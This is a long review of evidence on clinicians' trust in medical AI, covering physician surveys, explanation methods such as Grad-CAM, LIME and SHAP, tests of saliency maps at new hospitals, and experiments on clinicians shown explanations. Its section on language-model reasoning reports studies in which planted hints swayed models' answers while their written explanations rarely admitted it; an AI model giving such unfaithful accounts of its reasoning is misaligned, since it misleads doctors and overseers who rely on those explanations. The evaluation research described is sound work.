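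Evidence that doctors object to opacity itself is stronger in Germany. In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025), 76% of 498 physicians named a lack of transparency in AI decisions as a concern. The survey ran from February 2021 to January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and presented AI mainly as a tool for diagnosis. *Referring Physicians Prioritise Transparent AI in Radiology* (2025) reports a separate German survey of 169 internists, surgeons and general practitioners, the doctors who send patients for scans. Of these, 56% chose transparency as the most important requirement for trust, while 25% chose liability, 12% data protection audits and 7% something else. Proven accuracy was not a listed choice, so the result cannot show that these doctors prefer a transparent model to an accurate one.

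The referring physicians wanted "transparency" about more than a model's reasoning. They also wanted full disclosure of its training data, which a developer can provide for any neural network.

**Unproven accuracy** is at least as common a worry. Of all 941 physicians in the American survey, 79% were concerned about clinical errors by AI, and 81% said that proof of its success in practice would encourage them to use it. In the AMA survey, 88% thought it important that a trusted organisation validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time, while fewer than half thought it important that other physicians they knew were using the tool. Three-quarters of epocrates' respondents worried about accuracy.

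**Liability.** In the German survey of 498 physicians, 83% were concerned about liability for errors, even more than were concerned about transparency. Respondents could hold more than one party responsible for a wrong diagnosis involving AI, and 63% chose the physician, 57% the manufacturer and 37% the hospital. By contrast, the British public in the Royal Society's 2017 survey mostly blamed organisations for a machine's mistakes.

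The AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on liability had the best average rank, and 31% of respondents ranked them first. A requirement to explain a model's output was not among the seven, so the survey could not measure demand for one. A doctor who must answer for a decision has good reason to want to know how the model reached its advice, although an explanation does not settle who is liable if the advice is wrong.

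**Loss of control.** Physicians in the German survey on the whole disagreed that AI leads to a loss of control at work. The statement's average score was 3.67 out of 5, but the researchers had reversed the scale for negative statements, so higher scores mean stronger disagreement. In the AMA survey, 55% of physicians wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted responsibility for it. Doctors may therefore worry less about losing control to AI than about managers introducing it without asking them. In the same survey, 70% were concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, though only 28% had the same worry about themselves.

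**Workload.** Of the American academic physicians, 73% said better integration with their daily work would encourage them to use AI. A German radiologist doubted that AI would give doctors more time with patients, because a department that now reads 50 CT scans would be expected to read 60. Explanations could add to the workload by giving doctors more to read.

### When clinicians want an explanation

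*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 doctors, nurses and other staff from emergency departments and intensive care units at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta between February and April 2025. All 57 rated transparency important or very important, and 79% agreed that "Understanding AI outputs increases trust". Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

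The median answer was the midpoint of the scale, so these figures do not show that the other 53% thought AI unreliable. The statement about understanding is leading because it is hard to disagree with, and nobody asked the clinicians what they would give up for a better explanation. When they rated six features of a new system, they gave the highest average score to not disrupting their work.

Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues came closer to asking about a trade-off. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they interviewed 23 UK doctors about software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not need to understand how an algorithm reached its answer as long as its accuracy was assured. One emergency doctor said that in practice "I actually want to know less", because there was already too much to deal with.

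The researchers were developing an explainable ECG algorithm, so they had no obvious motive to play down explanations. They showed the doctors ECGs that the algorithm had coloured to mark abnormalities. The doctors liked the colours but cared much less that the method behind them was explainable. But the researchers defined explainability as fully understanding every step of an algorithm, and a doctor could consider that a waste of time and still want a one-sentence reason.

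The larger difficulty is that accuracy must be assured. A radiologist in the German interviews made the same point when he said he did not need to understand AI that was always correct, just as he trusted MRI without understanding it. No hospital can buy a model that is always correct, and good results elsewhere are weak evidence that a model will be accurate for local patients. The interviews therefore show that doctors would accept a model they do not understand if its accuracy were assured, but developers often cannot give that assurance.

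Some clinicians want an explanation only when they disagree with the model. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, studied 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina between March and September 2025. They had the staff try a mock-up of a system for predicting viral failure, in which treatment stops controlling the virus. One participant said they might open the explanation if the system rated a patient as high-risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably not if they agreed. Wu, Vera and colleagues present this as a general pattern, although their evidence is mostly that one participant's account. Some of the doctors in the German interviews said much the same, which makes the pattern more believable.

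Opening the explanation only when doctor and model disagree is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves cases unchecked when both make the same mistake. A chest X-ray network trained on radiologists' reports may miss disease in the same patients as a radiologist does, and then nobody would open the explanation.

Other HIV clinicians wanted an explanation to help them decide what to do next. One said that a risk score alone was useless because the patient's viral load already showed the risk. If the system reported that 15% of a patient's risk came from homelessness, the same clinician could ask a social worker about housing. This goes further than the method allows, because the explanations in the mock-up estimated only how much each input influenced a prediction, and an input can predict treatment failure without causing it. Finding the patient a home might well help, but the clinician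 could not tell from the score how much.

The HIV staff also wanted the model to consider housing, insurance and family support, as they did when judging a patient's risk. A list of the model's inputs would be enough to show that these were missing, even if the model were a black box. Some of their other complaints about explainability were even simpler. For example, one participant could not tell when measurements had been taken because the chart numbered a patient's visits instead of giving dates.

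Clinicians also differ over the form an explanation should take. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same prediction about worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP, which charts how much each input raised or lowered the predicted risk. They also valued counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the prediction to change, because these suggested actions to take. They found anchors, which are short rules, too superficial. No method met all their needs. Their preference for SHAP is useful to designers, but a SHAP chart can be clear and still misrepresent how the model works.

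Members of the public have also weighed accuracy against explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two five-day citizens' juries of 18 people in the UK. The jurors chose between three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, in two health care scenarios and two from other fields. They favoured accuracy in both health care scenarios, but valued explainability as much or more in the other two.

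This is better evidence than a survey question that asks about explanation without mentioning any trade-off, though 36 people is a small sample. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, acknowledged that the presentation may have led jurors to trust AI by stressing its accuracy and not its limitations. The jurors also had to take each system's stated accuracy as given, whereas a patient at a new hospital would need to know whether that figure still held.

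### Do the doubts come from known failures?

The ECG interviews show the clearest link between distrust and software errors. Doctors called the current software "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and one had learned in medical school not to rely on it. A junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine reported a major heart attack that they could not see on the tracing. These doctors had read enough ECGs to catch the software's mistakes. They had not yet seen future AI make mistakes, and they were more hopeful about it.

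Clinicians who complain about the software's errors are not necessarily describing a failure to generalise. The software might have performed just as badly at the hospitals where its developers tested it. A doctor sees the errors at one hospital and usually can't compare them with the software's results elsewhere.

Some of the staff Darla and colleagues interviewed gave reasons closer to the research on generalisation. An emergency physician complained that recorded vital signs contained a lot of "garbage". An intensive-care physician warned that AI could harm patients from groups with little data, because what holds for the majority may not hold for them. Tests of models on different patient groups support that warning. Of the 941 American academic physicians, 62% were also concerned about bias.

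The clinicians at Emory were less willing to trust AI for sicker patients. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% would trust it, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for one who was critically ill. This roughly matches the performance of Epic's sepsis models, which was worse where patients were sicker.

The clinicians may not have been thinking of such results. Darla and colleagues attribute the pattern to a belief that decisions about sicker patients need more human judgement. Epic's second version had also performed well at Emory. The survey covered AI in general, so it cannot show whether staff distrusted that model or whether they should have.

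Much of the doubt cannot come from using AI at work. Only 77 of the 941 American academic physicians reported currently using it in their practice, yet 79% were concerned about its errors. They may have read about failures, had bad experiences with other software, or be cautious about something new. One of the HIV clinicians was "inherently distrustful" of AI and objected more to how fast companies were releasing it than to any known fault.

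The epocrates figures suggest that the doctors who know AI best are the most sceptical, which is what we would expect if distrust came mainly from experience of failure. In the German survey, however, the physicians most familiar with AI were the most enthusiastic and the least sceptical. The two surveys are hard to compare because most of the German respondents were radiologists thinking about diagnostic tools in 2021, while the American users in 2026 were mainly producing notes and searching the literature. People who like AI are also more likely to seek it out, so familiarity may not be what made the Germans enthusiastic. And a doctor can be enthusiastic about AI in general while doubting a particular answer.

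Doctors' requests match the known failures better than their stated reasons do. Independent validation and continued monitoring, which 88% of the AMA's respondents considered important, would have exposed the first Epic model's poor performance before hundreds of hospitals relied on it. But when the AMA asked what evidence they looked for, respondents most often chose peer-reviewed literature (50%), followed by US clinical trials (40%). Doctors could not have learned which threshold to use in their own hospital from a good paper from another hospital.

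### Who answers, and what they mean by AI

The response rates for some of these surveys are unknown. Ratnaparkhi and colleagues wrote to 4,405 residency programmes, and coordinators at 645 confirmed that they had passed the survey on. The researchers acknowledge that many of the answers may have come from institutions already interested in AI. In the German survey, 61% of respondents were radiologists, partly because a radiological society had helped to distribute it. AI use can vary widely by specialty. In Verasight's survey, 19% of radiologists did not use AI, compared with 80% of psychiatrists, although each group had only about 25 people.

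In the largest survey, *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice Among Chinese Physicians* (2026), Shi, Tian and colleagues questioned 4,024 physicians through a professional website between January and April 2024. Senior doctors made up 73% of the sample but only about 35% of the profession. More than 90% of respondents were willing to use AI for each of six purposes, from writing records to assisting with surgery. Shi and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads and government support may explain the enthusiasm, but also that respondents may have given the answers they thought were expected. The questions allowed only yes-or-no answers, so a doctor with serious reservations could still count as willing.

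Shi and colleagues conclude that hospital support is a key driver of acceptance. They measured support by asking respondents whether hospitals *should* actively promote AI tools, not whether their own hospital did. Doctors who think hospitals should promote AI will tend to be willing to use it, so the finding is little help in working out what would persuade reluctant ones.

The word "AI" makes the clinicians' answers harder to interpret. The Chinese survey asked about "AI medical tools" and the American academic survey did not define the term, so one respondent may have been thinking of a chatbot and another of a scanner that marks possible tumours. In Atlanta, 8 of 11 interviewees preferred a mock alert that did not mention AI to one that did. The two versions differed in other ways, but some interviewees said they were tired of the label.

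*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in health-care AI. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. Some defined it as a willingness to rely on a system, others as a belief about how the system would behave. These differ, since a doctor on a busy shift could rely on a model without believing that it was right.

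### What clinicians say and what they do

In the survey of American academic physicians, 82% of those who could not use AI at work, or were unsure whether they could, said they would use it if allowed. But of the 146 respondents who already had permission, only 77 (53%) were using it. The two groups may differ, and some of the 146 probably had no tool suited to their work. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many doctors who say they would use AI would not do so in practice.

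Clinicians' promises to check a model's output deserve similar caution. In several of the interview studies, clinicians insisted that a human must verify AI advice and make the final decision. But one German anaesthetist admitted "I simply wouldn't check it anymore" once so much was happening in the background. Doctors could have corrected the cost-based algorithm's choice of patients for extra help, but they did little to change it.

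Hospitals could test some of these claims by using software to record whether a doctor opened an explanation, how long they looked at it, and whether they then followed the advice. If the HIV clinician's account is typical, doctors will open explanations mainly when they disagree with the model. These records would not show whether reading an explanation improved the decision. To find that out, researchers have to give explanations to only some doctors and check both groups' answers against the correct ones.

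## Tests of whether explanation methods reveal a model's errors

A doctor can use an explanation to catch a model's mistake only if explanations of wrong answers differ from explanations of right ones. Researchers can check this without doctors by running an explanation method on stored cases and comparing the results with the correct answers. In most tests, they have checked something easier, such as whether a heatmap covers the part of an X-ray where a radiologist sees disease.

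### How Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP work

Grad-CAM makes saliency maps. Inside an image network, each layer produces a stack of small grids, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last layer that still keeps track of position:

1. Choose an output, such as the score for pneumonia, and calculate how much it would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. Average the result over the grid to get one weight per grid.
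2. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
3. Set negative values to zero and stretch the result over the image as a heatmap.

The map is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is grid k and αₖ is its weight. In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grids measured only 14 by 14, so the map was a blurry patch, too coarse to outline a small nodule.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs only a model's outputs. For an image, it makes many copies with random patches greyed out and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present, with copies that resemble the original counting more. The patches with the largest weights in the linear model are the explanation. For a patient's record, the pieces could be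 symptoms. In the paper's illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Because the copies are random, a second run can give a different explanation of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this weakness.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the prediction for a patient about whom nothing is known, add the patient's features one at a time, and credit each feature with the change it makes to the prediction. That change depends on the order in which the features are added, so they average it over all possible orders.

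Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for patients with neither of two features, 20% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both. If we start from 10%, a patient with both features gets these credits, in percentage points:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A added first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| B added first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The starting risk and the credits for A and B add up to the prediction (10 + 20 + 30 = 60). But a different model, in which A always adds 20 points and B always adds 30, would produce the same explanation. In the original model, removing A from this patient would cut the predicted risk by 30 points, but a doctor who read A's credit as its effect would expect a cut of 20.

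The number of combinations doubles with each added feature. The Pittsburgh pneumonia data had 46 inputs, or about 70 trillion combinations, so software has to estimate each feature's credit. A common shortcut is to assume that features vary independently, but the model may then have to score implausible patients, such as a pregnant 90-year-old.

### Earlier tests of heatmaps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a saliency map that explains the network should change. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from Guided Backprop, a method that shows finer detail, hardly did. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. Such a map can look convincing on an X-ray simply because it traces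 the ribs and lungs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the earlier result for Guided Backprop depended on the images and the task, and that the method passed a modified version of the test. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues found that it also passed on chest X-rays.

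Arun and colleagues tested eight methods, and each failed at least one of their criteria. They compared each method's maps with an "average mask", which marks where pneumonia usually appears and ignores the patient's own X-ray. Only one method, XRAI, located pneumonia better than the mask (0.519 against 0.465, where 1 is perfect), and a network trained specifically to locate pneumonia reached 0.596. But XRAI's maps changed too little when the researchers randomised the network, so they were a poor guide to what it had learned.

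A more basic problem with location tests is that a low score can mean either a bad map or a bad model. If a COVID-19 detector relies on a marker in the corner of an X-ray, an accurate map should highlight the corner, but a location test would count that as a mistake. Selvaraju and colleagues tested maps more directly on everyday photographs by covering patches of each image and measuring how much the network's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and Grad-CAM's maps was 0.254, which was higher than for the rival methods they tested (0.168 to 0.220) but still weak.

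### A test at new hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) tested whether saliency maps can provide the warning a hospital would need, that a particular prediction is probably wrong. They used X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center to train a convolutional network, the type for which Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM, and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the networks decided whether each of up to 12 findings was present, which made 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and site, so there were many errors to detect.

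On 520 findings at Stanford, the Grad-CAM map peaked inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The convolutional network's rate ranged from 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH to 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) had also found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

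To test whether the maps could expose errors, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total weight, the score is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. They compared this score with the network's confidence, defined as the distance of its output from the decision threshold. In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance at telling correct flags from false alarms. The rows for "adding the map" show the change when the map was added to a detector that already used the network's confidence and its consistency on a mirror image of the X-ray.

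| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network: confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Convolutional network: map alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Convolutional network: adding the map | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer: map alone | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer: adding the map | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

If a hospital uses a detector calibrated at the NIH, the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. The networks' own confidence was a modest guide but had some practical use. Keeping the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-focused maps cut it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing flags by their maps was slightly worse than keeping them all.

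For the convolutional network, using the maps made error detection worse in Hanoi. Among otherwise similar flags, those with more focused maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi, so a rule fitted at the NIH adjusted its estimates in the wrong direction there. LIME and SHAP showed the same reversal, so the cause was not specific to Grad-CAM.

The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. Suppose that maps for enlarged hearts are always well focused and maps for thickened lung lining never are. Focused maps will then go with correct answers in a hospital where most of the heart flags are correct, and with wrong answers where most are wrong, even if the maps give no information about any individual heart. Within single findings, the convolutional network's maps were close to useless at both the NIH and Hanoi. Errors in the NIH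 labels, which came from radiologists' reports, may also have made some correct flags look like false alarms.

There is a mathematical reason to expect Grad-CAM to reveal little about errors in this kind of convolutional network. Before negative values are set to zero, the map adds up to the network's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows where the evidence for the score lies, and a confident false alarm can rest on strong evidence from the middle of the chest. Judging a method only on correct predictions is therefore risky. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5, but the network had correctly classified the X-ray behind each one, so the rating cannot show whether maps for its mistakes would have looked less plausible.

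Heatmaps could not have helped with the worst failure in the study. The convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it flagged about one of 121 affected X-rays. It still ranked X-rays with oedema above the others fairly well (AUROC 0.83), but nearly all the scores were below the threshold set at the NIH, so a doctor checking the heatmaps of flagged X-rays would have had almost none to check. Resetting the threshold on a sample of local X-rays would address the problem directly.

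Chapagai and colleagues tested only two image models in a single study. They did not try explanation methods designed for transformers, and no radiologist used the maps. Their measure would count a map as plausible even if it focused on the wrong part of the lung, and other measures, such as disagreement between explanation methods, might detect more errors. Some estimates for individual findings are weak, since only 16 of the Stanford X-rays showed a collapsed lung. Results may differ for other kinds of scan. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the map's peak fell on the tumour in 91% of 912 images. This is much better than on the chest X-rays, but locating tumours accurately does not show that the maps would reveal wrong answers.

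### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step in a chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if it describes how the model actually produced its answer. Researchers cannot tell whether it is faithful just by reading it, so they have to change something and see what happens.

The clearest evidence comes from planted hints. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. They added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose the wrong option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. The researchers knew that the hint had changed many of the answers, but someone reading the explanations would usually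 not have found out. A doctor who asks a chatbot "this is migraine, isn't it?" might get a similar result, though the study tested only blunt hints that named an option.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. The researchers required each step of a model's reasoning to quote a phrase from the question, then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. They see this as a sign that the models often justified their answers after the fact. But a phrase could be a genuine reason for an answer even if the answer stays the same without it. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash, a fever and white spots in the mouth, for example, would probably make the same diagnosis without the fever.

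Removing steps slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues also write, misleadingly, that it improved predictions more often than it harmed them. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, but ChatGPT had originally given only eight wrong answers.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a larger audit of 14 models. They changed clinically important details in exam questions, such as by turning "acute" into "chronic" or reversing a symptom. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these changes left the answer the same and went unmentioned in the reasoning. One model, asked about chronic mountain sickness, still discussed the acute form. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible after nearly all the edits they reviewed,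 so the unchanged answers were not necessarily mistakes, but it is worrying that the reasoning so rarely mentioned the new facts.

Xu and colleagues also deleted or altered parts of the written reasoning and had the models continue from there. Accuracy hardly changed, and asking nine of the models to answer without reasoning typically made little difference either. The paper calls reasoning "decorative" when it does not determine the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because decorative reasoning could still be a fair explanation of why the answer is right, and a doctor could still use it to check the answer.

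However, the 11 models were small and the questions were multiple choice. If a model can answer a question without writing anything down, its written reasoning is unlikely to affect its answer. Hard cases that need several steps of working might give a different result. Xu and colleagues did not save the reasoning of the three commercial models they tested, so the 72.9% does not include them.

Afolabi and colleagues describe two medical studies from 2025 that also found weaknesses. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and every model's accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that the models had partly relied on recognising familiar answers. Ji and colleagues tried seven kinds of hint and found no model that balanced safety and performance well.

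A test can mislead even when altering a model's reasoning changes its answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), on medical models that read both images and text, warns that a model may simply follow whatever text it receives. The tests most needed are ones that use ordinary clinical writing and follow a patient over time, which *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies as missing.

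### Explanations as a tool for developers

An explanation that is nearly useless for one patient can still help a developer who has thousands of cases. Suppose a heatmap looks odd for 30% of a model's false alarms and 20% of its correct flags, and that half of all flags are false. Among 2,000 flags, the developer would find 300 odd maps on false alarms and 200 on correct flags, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A doctor who sees one odd map learns only that the chance of a false alarm has risen from 50% to 60%. This fits the view of critics who accept explanations for troubleshooting but not as assurance about a single decision.

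Developers can also correct the errors that explanations reveal. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, and the researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

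Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in a program that classified online posts as Christian or atheist. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about religion. A version without many of the misleading words did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). People with no training in machine learning usually picked this better version when they saw LIME's explanations, whereas choosing by held-out accuracy would have favoured the worse one. LIME could also reveal that a medical model was using patients' ID numbers, a real case of leaked information that Ribeiro and colleagues mention.

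They also deliberately trained a bad model that identified wolves by the snow behind them, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 suspected that it might be using snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is encouraging, but snow is easy to recognise in a photograph. A developer may not know what a suspicious patch on an X-ray means, and would need to edit the image to test whether the patch affects the prediction, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

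Heatmaps can also help hospitals monitor a model in use. Chapagai and colleagues found that the average concentration of the maps changed between hospitals, so a hospital could track it for signs that its patients or scanners differ from those in the training data. But the direction of the change varied by finding and by network, so staff could not use it to judge whether the model had become less accurate.

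Some shortcuts have no particular location for a heatmap to highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". LIME cannot explain this model by greying out patches, because the tint is everywhere. The traces that let a network recognise the hospital in the pneumonia study were also spread across most of the X-ray, so a developer looking for a bright spot could easily have missed them.

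## Experiments on clinicians who are shown explanations

Heatmaps and written reasons do little to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, but clinicians have knowledge that the model lacks. A radiologist who sees a pneumonia detector highlight a shoulder might reject its answer. Researchers have tested whether clinicians catch such mistakes by comparing their decisions with and without explanations. On the whole, explanations affect how often people follow a model's advice more than they help people tell good advice from bad. The effect depends on how much the person knows and what form the explanation takes.

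### How the experiments work

In the usual design, clinicians judge a case alone, then with a model's answer, and then with the answer and an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under these three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and practice might explain it, since the heatmaps always came last. Other researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing which clinicians see explanations.

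Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether explanations help doctors. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and doctors accept its answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They accept 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. A merely persuasive explanation might raise acceptance to 90%, and they would then accept 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Their accuracy would probably improve, although they would be no better at spotting mistakes. At a hospital where the model is right only half the time, the same explanation would lead them to accept five more right answers and five more wrong ones per 100 cases.

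Researchers include cases in which the model is wrong, often deliberately, and report accuracy on those cases separately to detect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Some also tamper with the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors saw an explanation without being told that the contributions it assigned to a patient's features had been shuffled. If doctors do equally well with real and shuffled explanations, they are probably not using the content.

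Some cases mislead both doctors and models, so a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as a model may not have followed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that when physicians could see the model's wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the software hid the suggestion, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Without this comparison, the researchers might have attributed all 29 errors to automation bias.

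### Experiments before 2025

In a 2020 survey experiment by Diprose and colleagues, physicians preferred a model's output when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not change what they intended to do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. Neither result shows that explanations help doctors notice a model's mistakes, and extra confidence is harmful if the diagnosis is wrong.

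In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of explanations using a standard model and one they had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that was not significant.

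The researchers had chosen explanations that should have revealed the model's bias. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age such as bone density, and its heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, although the patient did not have it. Doctors may therefore miss a model's shortcut even when a heatmap correctly shows it. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so they may not have known what to look for.

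Specialists working in their own field are also vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that each group rated correctly was:

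| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A real product might have less influence if it made mistakes before anyone trusted it.

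### Lay people and doctors diagnosing skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that Nature Medicine published in August 2026, compared four ways of presenting a model's answer. Participants saw the diagnosis with the model's confidence, or the same answer with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a language model (GPT-4V).

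In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each judged 12 photographs, and the model was right about ten of them. Unaided accuracy averaged 69.7%, and these were the changes with the model's help, in percentage points:

| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
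| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm, compared with showing the model's answer alone, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

Participants still did best overall with written explanations, because the model was right five times out of six. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations would beat the answer by itself as long as the model was right more than about 58% of the time. But with either form of help, people would do better than they do alone only if the model was right at least 61% of the time. This is a reasonable case for explanations if only average accuracy matters. The case is much weaker for groups of patients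 for whom the model is often wrong, or if the extra errors are missed melanomas.

The explanations for wrong answers rarely included invented symptoms. More often, they applied a real diagnostic rule to an ambiguous feature, for example by calling a harmless mole asymmetrical. Someone who has never compared many moles can hardly judge whether the asymmetry is enough to matter. Lay people also followed correct advice more readily with written explanations than with heatmaps or similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, so the quality of the reasons did not explain why they were persuasive.

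The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions, without the patient's history or an examination, and typed up to three diagnoses. Without help, they got the first diagnosis right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the model's answer alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation.

The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that explanations made physicians less accurate. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4.4-point advantage. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, that clinicians "performed best" with only the prediction, which is true of the averages.

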